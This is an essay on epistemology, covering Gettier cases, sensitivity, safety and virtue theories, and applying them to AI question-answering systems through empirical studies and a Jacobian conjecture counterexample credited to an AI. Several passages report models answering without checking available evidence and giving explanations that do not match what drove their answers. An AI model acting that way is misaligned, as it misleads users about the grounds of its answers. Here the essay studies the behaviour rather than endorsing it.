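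Testing an explanation is often better than asking for one. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function that picks a random whole number. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but the model answered 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The code called these inputs "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the model had relied on the names instead of working through the code. The researchers also tried three tools that interpret a network's internal activity, but none made it easier to predict which changes would affect a model's behaviour.

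### Whether confidence follows the evidence

If a system does use evidence, its confidence should depend on how good that evidence is. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, questions with different kinds of evidence and asked how confident they were. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5 on science and arithmetic questions. "Right answer, bad reasons" means an explanation that reaches the right answer in science by luck or a vague memory, or in arithmetic through faulty working.

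| Evidence supplied | Science: confidence | Science: right | Arithmetic: confidence | Arithmetic: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 74.0% | 7.8% |
| Sound | 94.3% | 84.1% | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| Right answer, bad reasons | 83.5% | 85.4% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| Irrelevant | 71.4% | 53.0% | 76.5% | 6.6% |
| Conflicting with the sound evidence | 82.7% | 57.2% | 93.1% | 2.3% |

In arithmetic, faulty working made GPT-3.5 almost as confident as sound working did. Conflicting evidence raised its confidence, even though almost all its answers were wrong. GPT-4o did somewhat better, since faulty working lowered its confidence from 92.4 to 83.0 percent.

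The science results are harder to judge. It was reasonable for GPT-3.5 not to become more confident after reading a lucky guess. But it gave far more right answers after reading one than it did without evidence, so it was apparently copying answers from explanations that gave it no good reason to accept them, as a pupil would if he copied 1603 from Owen.

### Answering without checking

A system may also answer without adequate grounds when it could easily have obtained them. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, measured how often two models did this, using a method that doesn't depend on whether their answers were right.

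Each task showed a small table of five candidates and asked for the only one who qualified. Suppose Anna meets every condition, and Ben meets all but one, for which the table marks his value as not supplied. If the missing value rules Ben out, the right answer is Anna. Otherwise both qualify, and the right answer is that no single candidate is established. The instructions defined a missing value as unknown, not false. They also included the value's location and allowed the model one request to look it up.

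Bronder prepared two hidden completions of every table, one for each of these outcomes. The model received the same input in both cases, so if it answered "Anna" without checking, it would be right in one and wrong in the other. A separate program identified unsupported answers without needing the hidden value. It tried every possible missing value, and if the right answer depended on the value but the model had named a candidate anyway, it counted the answer as unsupported.

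Qwen3-32B gave 512 first responses to 256 prompts. It looked up the missing value in 469 of them, but in 33 it named a candidate without support. Gemma 4 31B looked up the value in all 512 of its responses and gave no unsupported answers.

Bronder then returned to the point at which Qwen had given each of the 33 answers and continued with three different replies to the lookup, equal in length and differing in only one character. Qwen withdrew all 33 answers when the reply counted against them, and kept all 33 when the reply supported them or contained no information. A second chance alone therefore did not lead Qwen to change its answers. The characters had different meanings in different prompts, so Qwen could not have succeeded by withdrawing its answer whenever it saw a particular letter.

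In a separate experiment with 64 such tasks, Qwen gave 21 unsupported answers, of which 10 were wrong and 11 were right by accident. An automatic rule detected these answers and supplied the missing values. Qwen then corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 right ones. Right answers rose from 54 to 64, and supported answers from 43 to 64. An examiner who marked only the final answers would have seen the 10 corrections but missed that the other 11 answers now rested on evidence too.

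These experiments clearly separate being right from having support, but they give little evidence of how often deployed systems answer without checking. They come from a single independent researcher, who ran two models locally on artificial tables. The models used different prompts and tool formats, and Gemma ran with settings chosen for Qwen, so the difference between Qwen's 33 failures and Gemma's 0 may not reflect the models themselves. Qwen's failures also depended on chance, since 29 of the 31 prompts that produced one did so in only one of two attempts. Bronder tested only whether Qwen would withdraw an unsupported answer, not whether new evidence would lead it to answer after wrongly declining.

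### A counterexample that anyone can check

In Bronder's tasks, the evidence came from outside, but in mathematics an answer can sometimes contain its own evidence, as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture does. The conjecture, which had been open since 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map describes, roughly, how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) states the conjecture for complex numbers: if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first.

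Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map that has this property but that nothing can reverse. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, the announcement credited the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the map. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives the map, which turns the numbers x, y and z into these three:

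- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

If x and y are 0 and z is −1/4, the results are −1/4, 0 and 0. Now let x be 1, y be −3/2 and z be 13/2. Then 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and the results are

- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4,
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0,
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Two different inputs give the same output, so no map can reverse this one. The determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes more algebra to confirm but no special insight. Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify, though a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. Ramos and colleagues also verified it with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

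Anyone who does this check no longer has to trust Fable. *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026) points out that people can verify the result by hand, however the AI found it. The check doesn't depend on whether Fable's written reasoning was faithful or how often its other answers are right. If Fable had merely said that the conjecture was false, mathematicians would have had only its reputation to judge by. People who can't follow the algebra still have to trust someone else's check, but they can choose a checker who had nothing to do with Fable.

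The example refutes the conjecture for three variables, and also for any larger number if the map is extended to leave the additional variables unchanged. The question is still open for two variables.

The check also doesn't explain why the map works. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, note that the AI gave no explanation, and they explain the combinations of variables in the formulas but not the coefficients. Gao's *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) reports that another mathematician, Speyer, found a geometric explanation four days after Alpöge refuted the conjecture. In those four days, people could know that the conjecture was false without understanding why.

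Reynolds uses mathematics as a contrast, because a proof can expose an error without any new observation of the world. Nobody can check the year of Elizabeth's death this way, because the number 1603 contains no evidence about when she died. Checking it requires going back to the records and relying on the people who made them.

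## Right by luck despite good grounds

Even a very good record sometimes contains a mistake. A reader who trusts the mistaken entry will usually form a false belief, but occasionally a second accident makes the belief true. She then has a true belief and good grounds for it, so she meets all three conditions of the justified-true-belief schema. Most philosophers would still say she doesn't know. They call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who made them famous.

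### Ten coins and a mirage

Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, starts by assuming that a person can be justified in believing something false. He also assumes that someone who is justified in believing one thing, and correctly deduces another from it, is justified in believing the second.

In one of Edmund Gettier's two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know either fact. His conclusion is true, he believes it and he has good evidence for it, but it is true because of the coins in his own pocket, not the ones he counted in Jones's.

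The Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a similar case around the year 770. We are looking for water on a hot day and think we see some. It is a mirage, but when we reach the spot, we find water under a rock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes a case from Peter of Mantua, a fourteenth-century Italian. Plato is running next to you and you mistake him for Socrates, so you believe that Socrates is running. Your belief is true, but only because Socrates is running in Rome.

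The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* finds two features in all Gettier cases. The person's grounds are good but could have led to a false belief, and something odd makes the belief true anyway. Philosophers could therefore avoid these cases by requiring grounds that can't mislead anyone, but then people would know very little. Most have tried to rule out the luck instead.

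### Two errors that cancel

A question-answering system can be right in the same way. Suppose it looks up Elizabeth I in a biographical record that is almost always correct. The record rightly says that she died at 69 but misprints her year of birth as 1534. The system adds 69 to 1534 and answers that she died in 1603.

Elizabeth was born in September 1533 and died in March, before her birthday. Adding a person's age at death to their year of birth gives the year of death only if they had already had their birthday that year. With the correct birth year, the system would therefore have added 69 to 1533 and wrongly answered 1602. The misprint made the birth year one year too late, which cancelled the error from the careless sum.

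| Birth year in the record | Adding the age | Adding the age and allowing for the birthday |
|---|---|---|
| 1533 (correct) | 1602 | 1603 |
| 1534 (misprint) | 1603 | 1604 |

This system's grounds are arguably weak, because its sum gives the right year for only about half of all people. We can strengthen them by changing the record. Suppose its editors promise to print the difference between the years of birth and death instead of the exact age, so that adding it to the birth year gives the year of death. They keep the promise for everyone except Elizabeth, for whom they print 69 instead of 70. The system now has a sound method and an excellent source, but it is right about Elizabeth only because the source contains two mistakes about her.

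*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) finds a form of the Gettier problem in the design of AI agents. Many designs don't clearly separate what an agent has observed from what a model has generated, so a generated claim can pass for knowledge even though nothing connects its support to the facts. For example, one program might guess that Elizabeth died in 1603 and save the guess in a database. Another program then finds the guess labelled as a record and uses it to answer a question. This is a true Gettier case only if the database is usually reliable and the guess was right.

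### No false premises

The simplest repair adds a fourth condition to the schema:

*S* did not infer the belief that *p* from anything false.

Here *S* is the believer and *p* is the proposition. The condition explains Gettier's case, because Smith reasoned from the false belief that Jones would get the job. It also explains ours, because the system reasoned from a false year of birth.

But some lucky beliefs don't seem to involve any reasoning. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James is sitting in a park and sees what looks like a dog in a field. It is a robot that nobody could tell from a dog by sight. A real dog is a few feet from the robot, out of his view. James is right that there is a dog in the field, but only by luck, and he formed the belief just by looking, without inferring it from anything.

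A defender of the repair could reply that James must first have falsely judged that the thing in front of him was a dog. That reply doesn't work for Henry, the driver in Goldman's original 1976 version of the barn example. Henry is passing through a county full of barn facades and happens to look at the only real barn. He makes no mistake in judging that it is a barn, but most philosophers deny that he knows it is one.

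The condition also rules out too much. Suppose a historian dates Elizabeth's death from five genuine letters and a sixth that agrees with them but is forged. Her premise that the sixth letter is genuine is false, but she surely knows the year. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a weaker condition, which requires only that the essential grounds be true. The historian meets it because she doesn't need the sixth letter, but Henry meets it too, so it doesn't exclude his case.

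### Would the answer have been different?

In 1981, the American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that knowledge has to track the truth. Philosophers call his best-known condition sensitivity:

If *p* were false, *S* would not believe that *p*.

To apply the sensitivity condition, we imagine the situation most like the real one in which *p* is false, and ask what *S* would believe there. In Dharmottara's case, we would have seen the same mirage if there had been no water under the rock, so our belief isn't sensitive.

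The system's answer isn't sensitive either. The smallest change to history that would make 1603 wrong is Elizabeth dying twelve weeks earlier, at the end of December 1602. She would still have been 69, so if the record contained the same misprint, the system would still have added 69 to 1534 and answered 1603. With a larger change, such as Elizabeth living until the spring of 1604 and dying at 70, the system would have added 70 to 1534 and correctly answered 1604. The verdict therefore depends on which alternative is closest to what happened.

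Saul Kripke found a problem with Nozick's condition by varying the barn example. Suppose that in Henry's county real barns are always red and facades always green, though Henry doesn't know that the colour matters. If he weren't looking at a barn, he might be looking at a green facade and still think it was a barn. But if he weren't looking at a red barn, he wouldn't think he was. His belief that he sees a red barn therefore meets the condition, even though his belief that he sees a barn does not. It would be very strange if he knew that he saw a red barn but not that he saw a barn.

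The condition also has odd results for people who aren't in Gettier cases. If George had lost his hands in an accident, he would have noticed, so his belief that he has hands is sensitive. But if a demon had taken his hands and were deceiving him into thinking he still had them, he would still believe that there was no demon. On Nozick's condition, then, George can know that he has hands but can't know that he isn't the handless victim of a demon. Keith DeRose calls such combinations "abominable".

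Sensitivity requires that if a belief were false, you wouldn't hold it. This condition has odd results even in ordinary cases. Suppose Priya looked up the year of Elizabeth's death in a good reference book and read that it was 1603. If Elizabeth had died in 1602, the book would have given that year, and Priya would have believed it. But if the book had misprinted the year, she would still have believed the book was right. So if knowledge requires sensitivity, she could know that Elizabeth died in 1603 without knowing that her book has the right year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most epistemologists now reject sensitivity because of results like this.

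### Could it easily have been wrong?

Ernest Sosa suggested in 1999 that we should turn Nozick's condition around. Instead of asking what a person would believe if *p* were false, we ask whether *p* would be false if the person believed it. In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then not A", so the two conditions might seem to be the same. Sosa holds that this rule fails for statements about what would happen. His condition, called safety, is clearest in this form:

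In all nearby situations in which *S* believes that *p*, *p* is true.

A nearby situation is one that could easily have come about. George's belief that no demon is deceiving him is safe as long as there are no demons in any nearby situation. Priya's belief that her book has the right year is safe if the editors were careful enough that they couldn't easily have got it wrong. So both can know these things, and we avoid the abominable combinations. Henry's belief isn't safe, because he could easily have been looking at a facade. Duncan Pritchard, another prominent defender of safety, has also treated it as a way to keep luck out of knowledge.

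The condition is too easy to meet in mathematics. A pupil who guesses that 17 times 23 is 391 has a belief that couldn't have been false, because 391 is always the right answer. A better test is whether the same way of answering could easily have produced a false answer, as the pupil's guessing could have produced 381.

We need this version for the system too. Elizabeth died four centuries ago, and the misprint is already on the page. If we hold both facts fixed, the system will always correctly answer 1603. Its answer looks unsafe only if we consider how things could have gone differently. The printer could easily have got the year right, and then the first system would have answered 1602.

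Juan Comesaña argues that a person can know something even when their belief isn't safe, meaning that it could easily have been false. In his example, Judy gives every guest the same accurate directions to a Halloween party, but the host wants to keep Michael away and will move the party if Judy sees him. One guest nearly came in a very realistic Michael costume but chose a different one at the last minute. Once Judy tells him where the party is, he seems to know, even though he would have ended up with a false belief if he had worn the Michael costume.

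Defenders of safety can reply that a change of costume makes the situation too different to count as nearby, but then they have to explain what does count. Williamson, who also thinks that knowledge must be safe, admits that we may sometimes have to decide whether someone knows before we can decide whether their belief is safe. This is a serious problem if we want to define knowledge by means of safety, though not if we only want to understand how the two are related.

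### The archer and the wind

Sosa later put less emphasis on luck and more on skill. He compares a believer to an archer, whose shot we can judge in three ways. It is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if the archer shot skilfully, and apt if it hits the target because of the archer's skill. Suppose a gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another gust blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it hits the target thanks to the second gust rather than the archer's skill.

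For Sosa, a person knows something if they believe it and are right because of their skill. This clearly explains Gettier's cases. Smith reasoned well, but the president's mistake misled him, and he was right only because of the coins in his own pocket. The system with the excellent record also used a sound method, but its answer was right only because two misprints happened to cancel out.

Henry's case is harder, because nothing interfered with his perception. He has good eyesight, looked at a real barn and recognised it. Some defenders of Sosa's approach say Henry loses the ability to recognise barns when he enters a county full of facades. Others say he keeps the ability but is right because of luck, not skill. Sosa himself accepts that Henry knows he is looking at a barn. He thinks Henry seems not to know because Henry lacks reflective knowledge, which would require some view of how reliable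 his eyesight is in that county.

The theory also has to give people credit for what they learn from others. Priya's skill was in choosing a good book and reading it correctly, but the editors were mostly responsible for getting the year right. If she knows when Elizabeth died, then a person can know something through skill that is mostly someone else's. This matters for systems that answer from documents, because much of the skill comes from their designers and the documents' authors.

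### Zagzebski's recipe

By the 1990s, philosophers had been proposing repairs and finding counterexamples for thirty years. Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, argues that this was no accident. Suppose someone defines knowledge as justified true belief plus some further condition, and a false belief could meet everything in the definition except truth. We can then produce a counterexample in two steps:

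1. Find a belief that is justified and meets the further condition, but is false through bad luck.
2. Add a piece of good luck that makes the belief true, and leave everything else as it was.

Zagzebski applies the recipe to Alvin Plantinga's proposal that knowledge requires faculties that are working properly in a suitable environment. Mary has good eyesight and has often recognised her husband in his usual chair, in slightly dim light, from fifteen feet away. Today the man in the chair is her husband's brother, who she has good reason to think is in Australia. She believes her husband is in the living room. Her eyes are working as well as ever and nobody is trying to fool her, but she is wrong. If her husband were also in the room, somewhere she couldn't see him, her belief would be true, but she still wouldn't know he was there.

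Some philosophers have proposed instead that a person's justification must survive the discovery of further evidence. If it has to survive every possible discovery, no false belief can meet the condition, because evidence that the belief is false would count too. Under a weaker version, a justified belief can still be true by luck. Suppose Dr Jones has excellent evidence that her patient has a certain virus. He has all the symptoms, his antibody levels are very high, and no other known virus fits. In fact an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies remain from an old infection. But the patient has also just caught the virus she suspects, too recently for it to have affected the symptoms or the test. Dr Jones is right, but her evidence has nothing to do with his current infection with that virus.

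The recipe also produces the robot dog case. If there is only a robot in the field, James has a justified false belief that he didn't infer from anything false. Adding a real dog makes the belief true. But the recipe can't produce a counterexample to safety, because it has to start from a false belief that is safe. No false belief is safe, since the actual situation counts as a nearby one. The recipe also fails against Sosa's apt belief, which is true by definition. Critics of these theories need other kinds of examples, such as the Halloween party and the barns.

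Zagzebski considers three responses. We could say that nobody is ever justified in believing something false, but then doctors in 1975 were not justified in believing that stress caused ulcers, however good their evidence was. We could accept that knowledge involves a great deal of luck, and say that Smith knows after all. Or we could add to the definition of knowledge that the belief must not be true merely by luck. This last condition is plausible, but some luck is harmless, like the luck of glancing out of a window at the right moment. We may have to define harmful luck as the kind that prevents people from knowing, which would make the definition of knowledge circular.

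She concludes that knowing requires reaching the truth by the right cognitive process. Justification requires only a process that usually leads to the truth, so the process can fail in a particular case and the person can still end up with a true belief by accident.

### Putting knowledge first

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson argues that philosophers were wrong to try to define knowledge in terms of simpler concepts such as belief and justification. We can't define every concept in terms of simpler ones, and he thinks knowledge is a basic one that we should use to explain others. This approach is called "knowledge first".

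Williamson still thinks that knowledge requires truth, belief, justification and safety, but he denies that it can be defined by combining such conditions. One of his positive claims about knowledge is that a person's evidence consists of exactly what they know. On this view, Smith's evidence includes the fact that the president said Jones would get the job, but not that Jones would get it, because that is false. Smith therefore has weaker evidence than he thinks. Similarly, the false birth year 1534 could never be part of anyone's evidence about Elizabeth, though the fact that a record gives that year could be.

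The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no very straightforward argument for putting knowledge first. The case for this approach depends mainly on how much it helps to explain. The failure of so many definitions of knowledge also supports it, but doesn't prove that the next one will fail. People can use conditions such as safety to check whether an answer was lucky without treating them as parts of a definition.

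### What people say about lucky beliefs

These arguments rely on the judgement that people like Smith don't know. In 2001, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich reported evidence that this judgement varies between cultures, which would have made it a doubtful basis for a theory. Machery, Stich and colleagues tested it on 2,230 people at 24 sites, in 17 languages (*The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*).

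The participants read about Paul Jones, whose wife, Mary, is hours late coming home. A hospital tells him that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash, so he believes his wife is in hospital. The patient is another woman with the same name, but his belief is true because his wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital.

The researchers first asked participants if Paul knew whether his wife was in hospital. Most people in Britain, the United States, Brazil and China said that he didn't, while most in France, Italy, Iran and Lebanon said that he did. Later they asked participants to choose between saying that he knew and saying that he thought he knew but didn't actually know. At 23 of the 24 sites, between about 70 and 90 percent chose the second description. The exception was a group of only 21 Bedouins in Israel.

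Machery and colleagues trust the second question more, because people sometimes say "he knew" when they only mean that he felt certain. That is reasonable, as the remarks about ulcers showed. But the second question also gives participants an explanation of what is wrong with Paul's belief, which some of them might not have thought of themselves. The results are good evidence that people in very different places can see the difference between Paul's belief and knowledge, but weaker evidence that people everywhere use the word "know" to mark it.

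Cases like Henry's produce less agreement. In 2015, Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw wrote a story about a man who correctly identifies an animal. In one version, nearly identical animals of another species surround it, and in another there are no lookalikes. Among 98 people who each read one of these two versions, they found no clear difference in how often each group said that the man knew. Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment with more than 4,700 people in 19 regions and added stories about a barn among facades and a diamond among fakes. This time, participants were 1.86 times more likely to say that the person knew when there were no fakes.

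The difference varied in size from story to story and was again smallest for the animal story. The researchers had also excluded about 46 percent of participants for wrong or missing answers to questions about what had happened in the stories. Some epistemologists deny that the barns are a Gettier case, so a theory on which Henry knows, such as Sosa's, has less to explain away than one on which Smith knows.

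### Testing an answer for luck

We can use sensitivity and safety to test question-answering systems, even if neither completes a definition of knowledge. One test is to alter the record. When we correct the misprint from 1534 to 1533, the first system changes its answer from 1603 to 1602. This shows that the answer depended on the record, and that the system had been right by luck, since correcting a mistake made its answer wrong.

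This tests sensitivity to evidence, whereas Nozick was concerned with what would happen if the facts were different. We can change a record of Elizabeth's death, but not the year in which she died. A system that faithfully follows a record is sensitive to the facts only if the people who made the record were too. Bronder came closer to Nozick's condition by giving a model identical prompts with different hidden facts. A single altered record may also be inconclusive, because Kim and colleagues found that language models responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence.

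We can test for safety by varying what could easily have been different, such as the wording of the question or the source. We might ask when the last Tudor monarch died, or give the system another record with the correct year of birth. That record must come from an independent source, because a website that copied the misprint would lead to the same lucky answer. We can also ask about other people. This table shows what happens if the first system has accurate records of four other Tudor monarchs and still adds the age to the year of birth.

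| Monarch | Born | Died | Age | The system's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry VII | January 1457 | April 1509 | 52 | 1509 (right) |
| Henry VIII | June 1491 | January 1547 | 55 | 1546 (wrong) |
| Edward VI | October 1537 | July 1553 | 15 | 1552 (wrong) |
| Mary I | February 1516 | November 1558 | 42 | 1558 (right) |

Repeating the question about Elizabeth would reveal none of this, because the system would read the same record, do the same sum and answer 1603 every time.

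Even varied questions give less assurance than people may expect. Suppose a system fails on a proportion *r* of the questions that we might ask, and we choose *n* of them at random. The probability that it makes no mistakes is

(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *r* is 0.05 and *n* is 60, this comes to 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 0.046. So a system that fails one time in twenty still has nearly a 5 percent chance of passing all 60 trials.

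| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 60 trials |
|---|---|
| 1% | 55% |
| 2% | 30% |
| 5% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 0.2% |

At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 60 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 4.9 percent. Ruling out rates above 1 percent would take 299 such trials. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation, which is 5 percent for 60 trials. These figures assume that the trials are independent, but sixty rewordings of one question about Elizabeth may amount to little more than one trial of the system's method.

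A belief that is hardly ever wrong may still be unsafe, such as a lottery ticket holder's belief that her ticket will lose. Some philosophers think that how low the failure rate should be depends on what is at stake. In an example by Jason Stanley, Hannah says on a Friday that she knows her bank will be open the next day, because she was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. If she had an important bill to pay and almost no money in her account, she might say on the same evidence that she doesn't know, because banks sometimes change their hours. Stanley concludes that higher stakes make it harder to know something, but his critics say they only make it more important to check. On either view, 60 trials without a failure might be enough for a system that answers quiz questions but not for one that recommends doses of medicine.

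### Good advice with the wrong explanation

A system can also give good advice and be wrong about why it works. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, asked Claude Opus 4.5 to make ten small programs run faster by giving instructions to the compiler, the software that translates a program into a form the processor can run. In each round, the model saw measurements of the processor's activity, suggested what was slowing the program down, and chose one of 12 changes. The researcher then checked whether the program ran faster and whether the measurements had changed as the model's explanation predicted.

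The model's choices worked 72 percent of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements only 41 percent of the time. For one program, it recommended processing several numbers at once to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3 percent faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed from 22.2 percent.

The pattern reversed in a second task, where the model had to choose settings for training a small image-recognition network and could directly see how the training was going. Its explanations were right 90 percent of the time, but its choices worked only 60 percent of the time. In one round, it correctly explained why the training had become unstable, but its remedy made the network's errors worse.

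The explanation scores are approximate because a measurement can change as predicted for some other reason, and a correct explanation can concern something the measurements don't capture. Chacón Sartori estimates that each score could be off by 10 to 15 percentage points. The 72 percent success rate is also uncertain. It is hard to reconcile with a separate experiment on how much of its history the model should see, in which the model's choices worked on average only 20 to 33 percent of the time.

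Chacón Sartori compares the successes in the first task with Gettier cases, and says that the model succeeded without the skill that Sosa requires. The wrong explanations alone don't show that the model lacked this skill. For decades, programmers have written about making code faster, and the model may have learned from them which changes usually help. In that case its advice came from a fairly reliable source, and only the explanation was wrong. A chicken-sexer with a mistaken theory of how she tells chicks apart would be in the same position.

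If the model did choose its advice because of the false explanation, it reasoned from a false premise to a recommendation that worked, just as Smith reasoned from a false premise to a true conclusion. We could test this by telling the model that cache misses are not the problem and seeing whether it withdraws the advice. If it makes the same recommendation with a new explanation, the advice probably didn't depend on the first one.

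## Whether a machine can be the one who knows

Suppose a system finds a sound record of Elizabeth I's death, reads it correctly, answers that she died in 1603, and passes every test meant to rule out a lucky guess. The historians who made the record knew the year, and the user who reads the answer may come to know it too. It is less clear whether the system knows it. Some philosophers think such systems know a great deal, some think they know no more than a map does, and others judge the answers without deciding whether the system knows anything.

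### Knowledge as an ability

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, distinguish "worldly" from "instrumental" knowledge. Worldly knowledge, the ordinary kind, relies on a world model, a simplified mental picture that preserves how real things are arranged and affect one another. A person who knows that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball can picture how each would move. Instrumental knowledge is an ability to perform tasks. A language model has this kind of knowledge if it responds well enough to a wide enough range of prompts, with answers that are often relevant and approximately true.

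This second definition keeps a connection with truth but replaces belief and justification with an ability, so a system can have instrumental knowledge without having outright beliefs. Its drawback is that it describes performance across many questions and doesn't establish whether a particular answer is known. A system with plenty of instrumental knowledge of English history could still be right about Elizabeth by luck.

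Reliable answers to one wording of a question may not show worldly knowledge either. Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, about the ball and the box ten times, and it was right every time. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it wrongly said eight times out of ten that the cube on the sphere was easier. They suggest the model may have compared how plausible the phrases were, given how words occur together in text, instead of working out how the objects would behave.

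Yildirim and Paul also describe evidence that predicting text can produce a world model. Other researchers trained a small language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, using only lists of moves from random games. They could tell from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. When they altered this internal board, the model's predictions changed to fit the new position. But Othello is much simpler than the real world, and the training took more than a million examples. Yildirim and Paul concede that it takes "a leap of faith" to suppose that models trained on ordinary language recover the causal structure of the real world. They expect such models to have mostly instrumental knowledge, with limited worldly knowledge.

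### The map and the abacus

Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don't know anything*, reject even this. A map doesn't know the way home, they write, and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. Both are tools, and the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. In their view, language models are also tools that we use for our tasks, and they have no tasks of their own and, strictly speaking, don't do anything.

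Goddu and colleagues also argue that being able to predict something is not the same as understanding it. Someone who sees lights on a wall repeatedly go green, yellow, red can predict that green comes after red without realising that a traffic light outside is producing the pattern, or knowing what would change it. They think people learn about causes by acting and seeing what difference it makes. Psychologists already call this kind of learning "instrumental", as when an animal learns that pressing a lever brings food, so Goddu and colleagues consider the word misleading when it is used for the ability to predict.

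Comparing language models to tools doesn't settle the question, because something that serves human purposes can still know things. People breed and train guide dogs for human purposes, and a guide dog may still know the way to the station. Goddu and colleagues could reply that a dog also has needs and aims of its own, while a map has none. But then their case depends on language models not being agents, which they mostly assume in their two-page letter. Some models also now do more than predict. In Chacón Sartori's experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 chose changes to programs and then received the result of each one. That is closer to experimenting than to passively observing, though it doesn't show that the model had any aims of its own.

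Unlike a map, which records what its maker knew, an abacus can show a sum that nobody knew before. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was more like the sum, because neither the makers of Claude Fable nor its users knew of it until Fable's work led to it. Goddu and colleagues can consistently say that nobody knew the conjecture was false until a person read and checked the result. The argument about causes matters less for a question like ours, since a pupil can know that Elizabeth died in 1603 without knowing what killed her.

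*Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026) also attributes the intelligence to people, not to the models. It reports that a panel of models and a panel of humans responded very differently to a new version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show. It describes "overshadowing", in which so much has been written about a question that models give the standard answer even when a small change to the question has made that answer nonsensical. This is good evidence that a model doesn't know the answer to the altered question. It is weaker evidence that the model doesn't know the answer to the original, since people also recite familiar answers without listening properly.

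### Going the whole hog

At the other extreme, Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that can know, believe and want things. They leave consciousness aside. They also warn against treating mistakes as proof that something lacks a mind, because children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody doubts that they have minds.

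Their argument starts from what they regard as a simple observation. If we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells us that it is Paris. They then add a series of links between mental states, of which two matter most here:

- If something can be relied on to get many different questions about a subject right, it has some knowledge of that subject.
- Anything that knows things also believes them.

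Cappelen and Dever infer belief from knowledge, whereas the researchers who search a network for belief-like patterns hope to find the belief first. Cappelen and Dever think it is reasonable to rely on the links behind their inference unless there is strong evidence against doing so, but they don't claim that these links hold necessarily.

A sceptic may object that a language model has no senses, so it has no evidence and can't be justified in believing anything. Cappelen and Dever reply that if you tell ChatGPT the colour of your car and later ask for it, its evidence is what you told it. It is harder to say what its evidence is for the capital of Mongolia, because you haven't told it that. They doubt that learning from the training text counts as being told, since a model doesn't understand English until it has been trained. Models also reject some of what was in the text and know things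 that weren't in it.

They suggest instead that a model believes something because it is inclined to say it, and that this inclination is also its evidence. They compare this with our sense of grammar. A badly formed sentence sounds wrong to us, and we treat that feeling as evidence even when we can't state the rule. Long exposure to the language produced the feeling, much as training produced the model's inclinations. They also suggest that these inclinations could be a way of "seeing" what the world is like, but allow that the differences between the two kinds of training might matter.

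Grammar seems to differ from historical fact in a way that matters here, because how people speak helps determine what is grammatical but has no effect on when Elizabeth died. Exposure to speech is therefore a good guide to grammar, whereas an inclination to say "1603" is good evidence only if the training text reflects the facts and the model has preserved them. That is plausible for a famous queen but not for a stranger's birthday, and DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's. If Cappelen and Dever answer that only dependable inclinations count as evidence, they come close to accepting reliabilism.

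They also point out that ChatGPT can give reasons. When they asked whether the Velvet Underground influenced punk, it cited the band's abrasive sound, its lyrics and the groups it inspired. But experiments on written reasoning have shown that a model can give a good reason that played little part in producing its answer.

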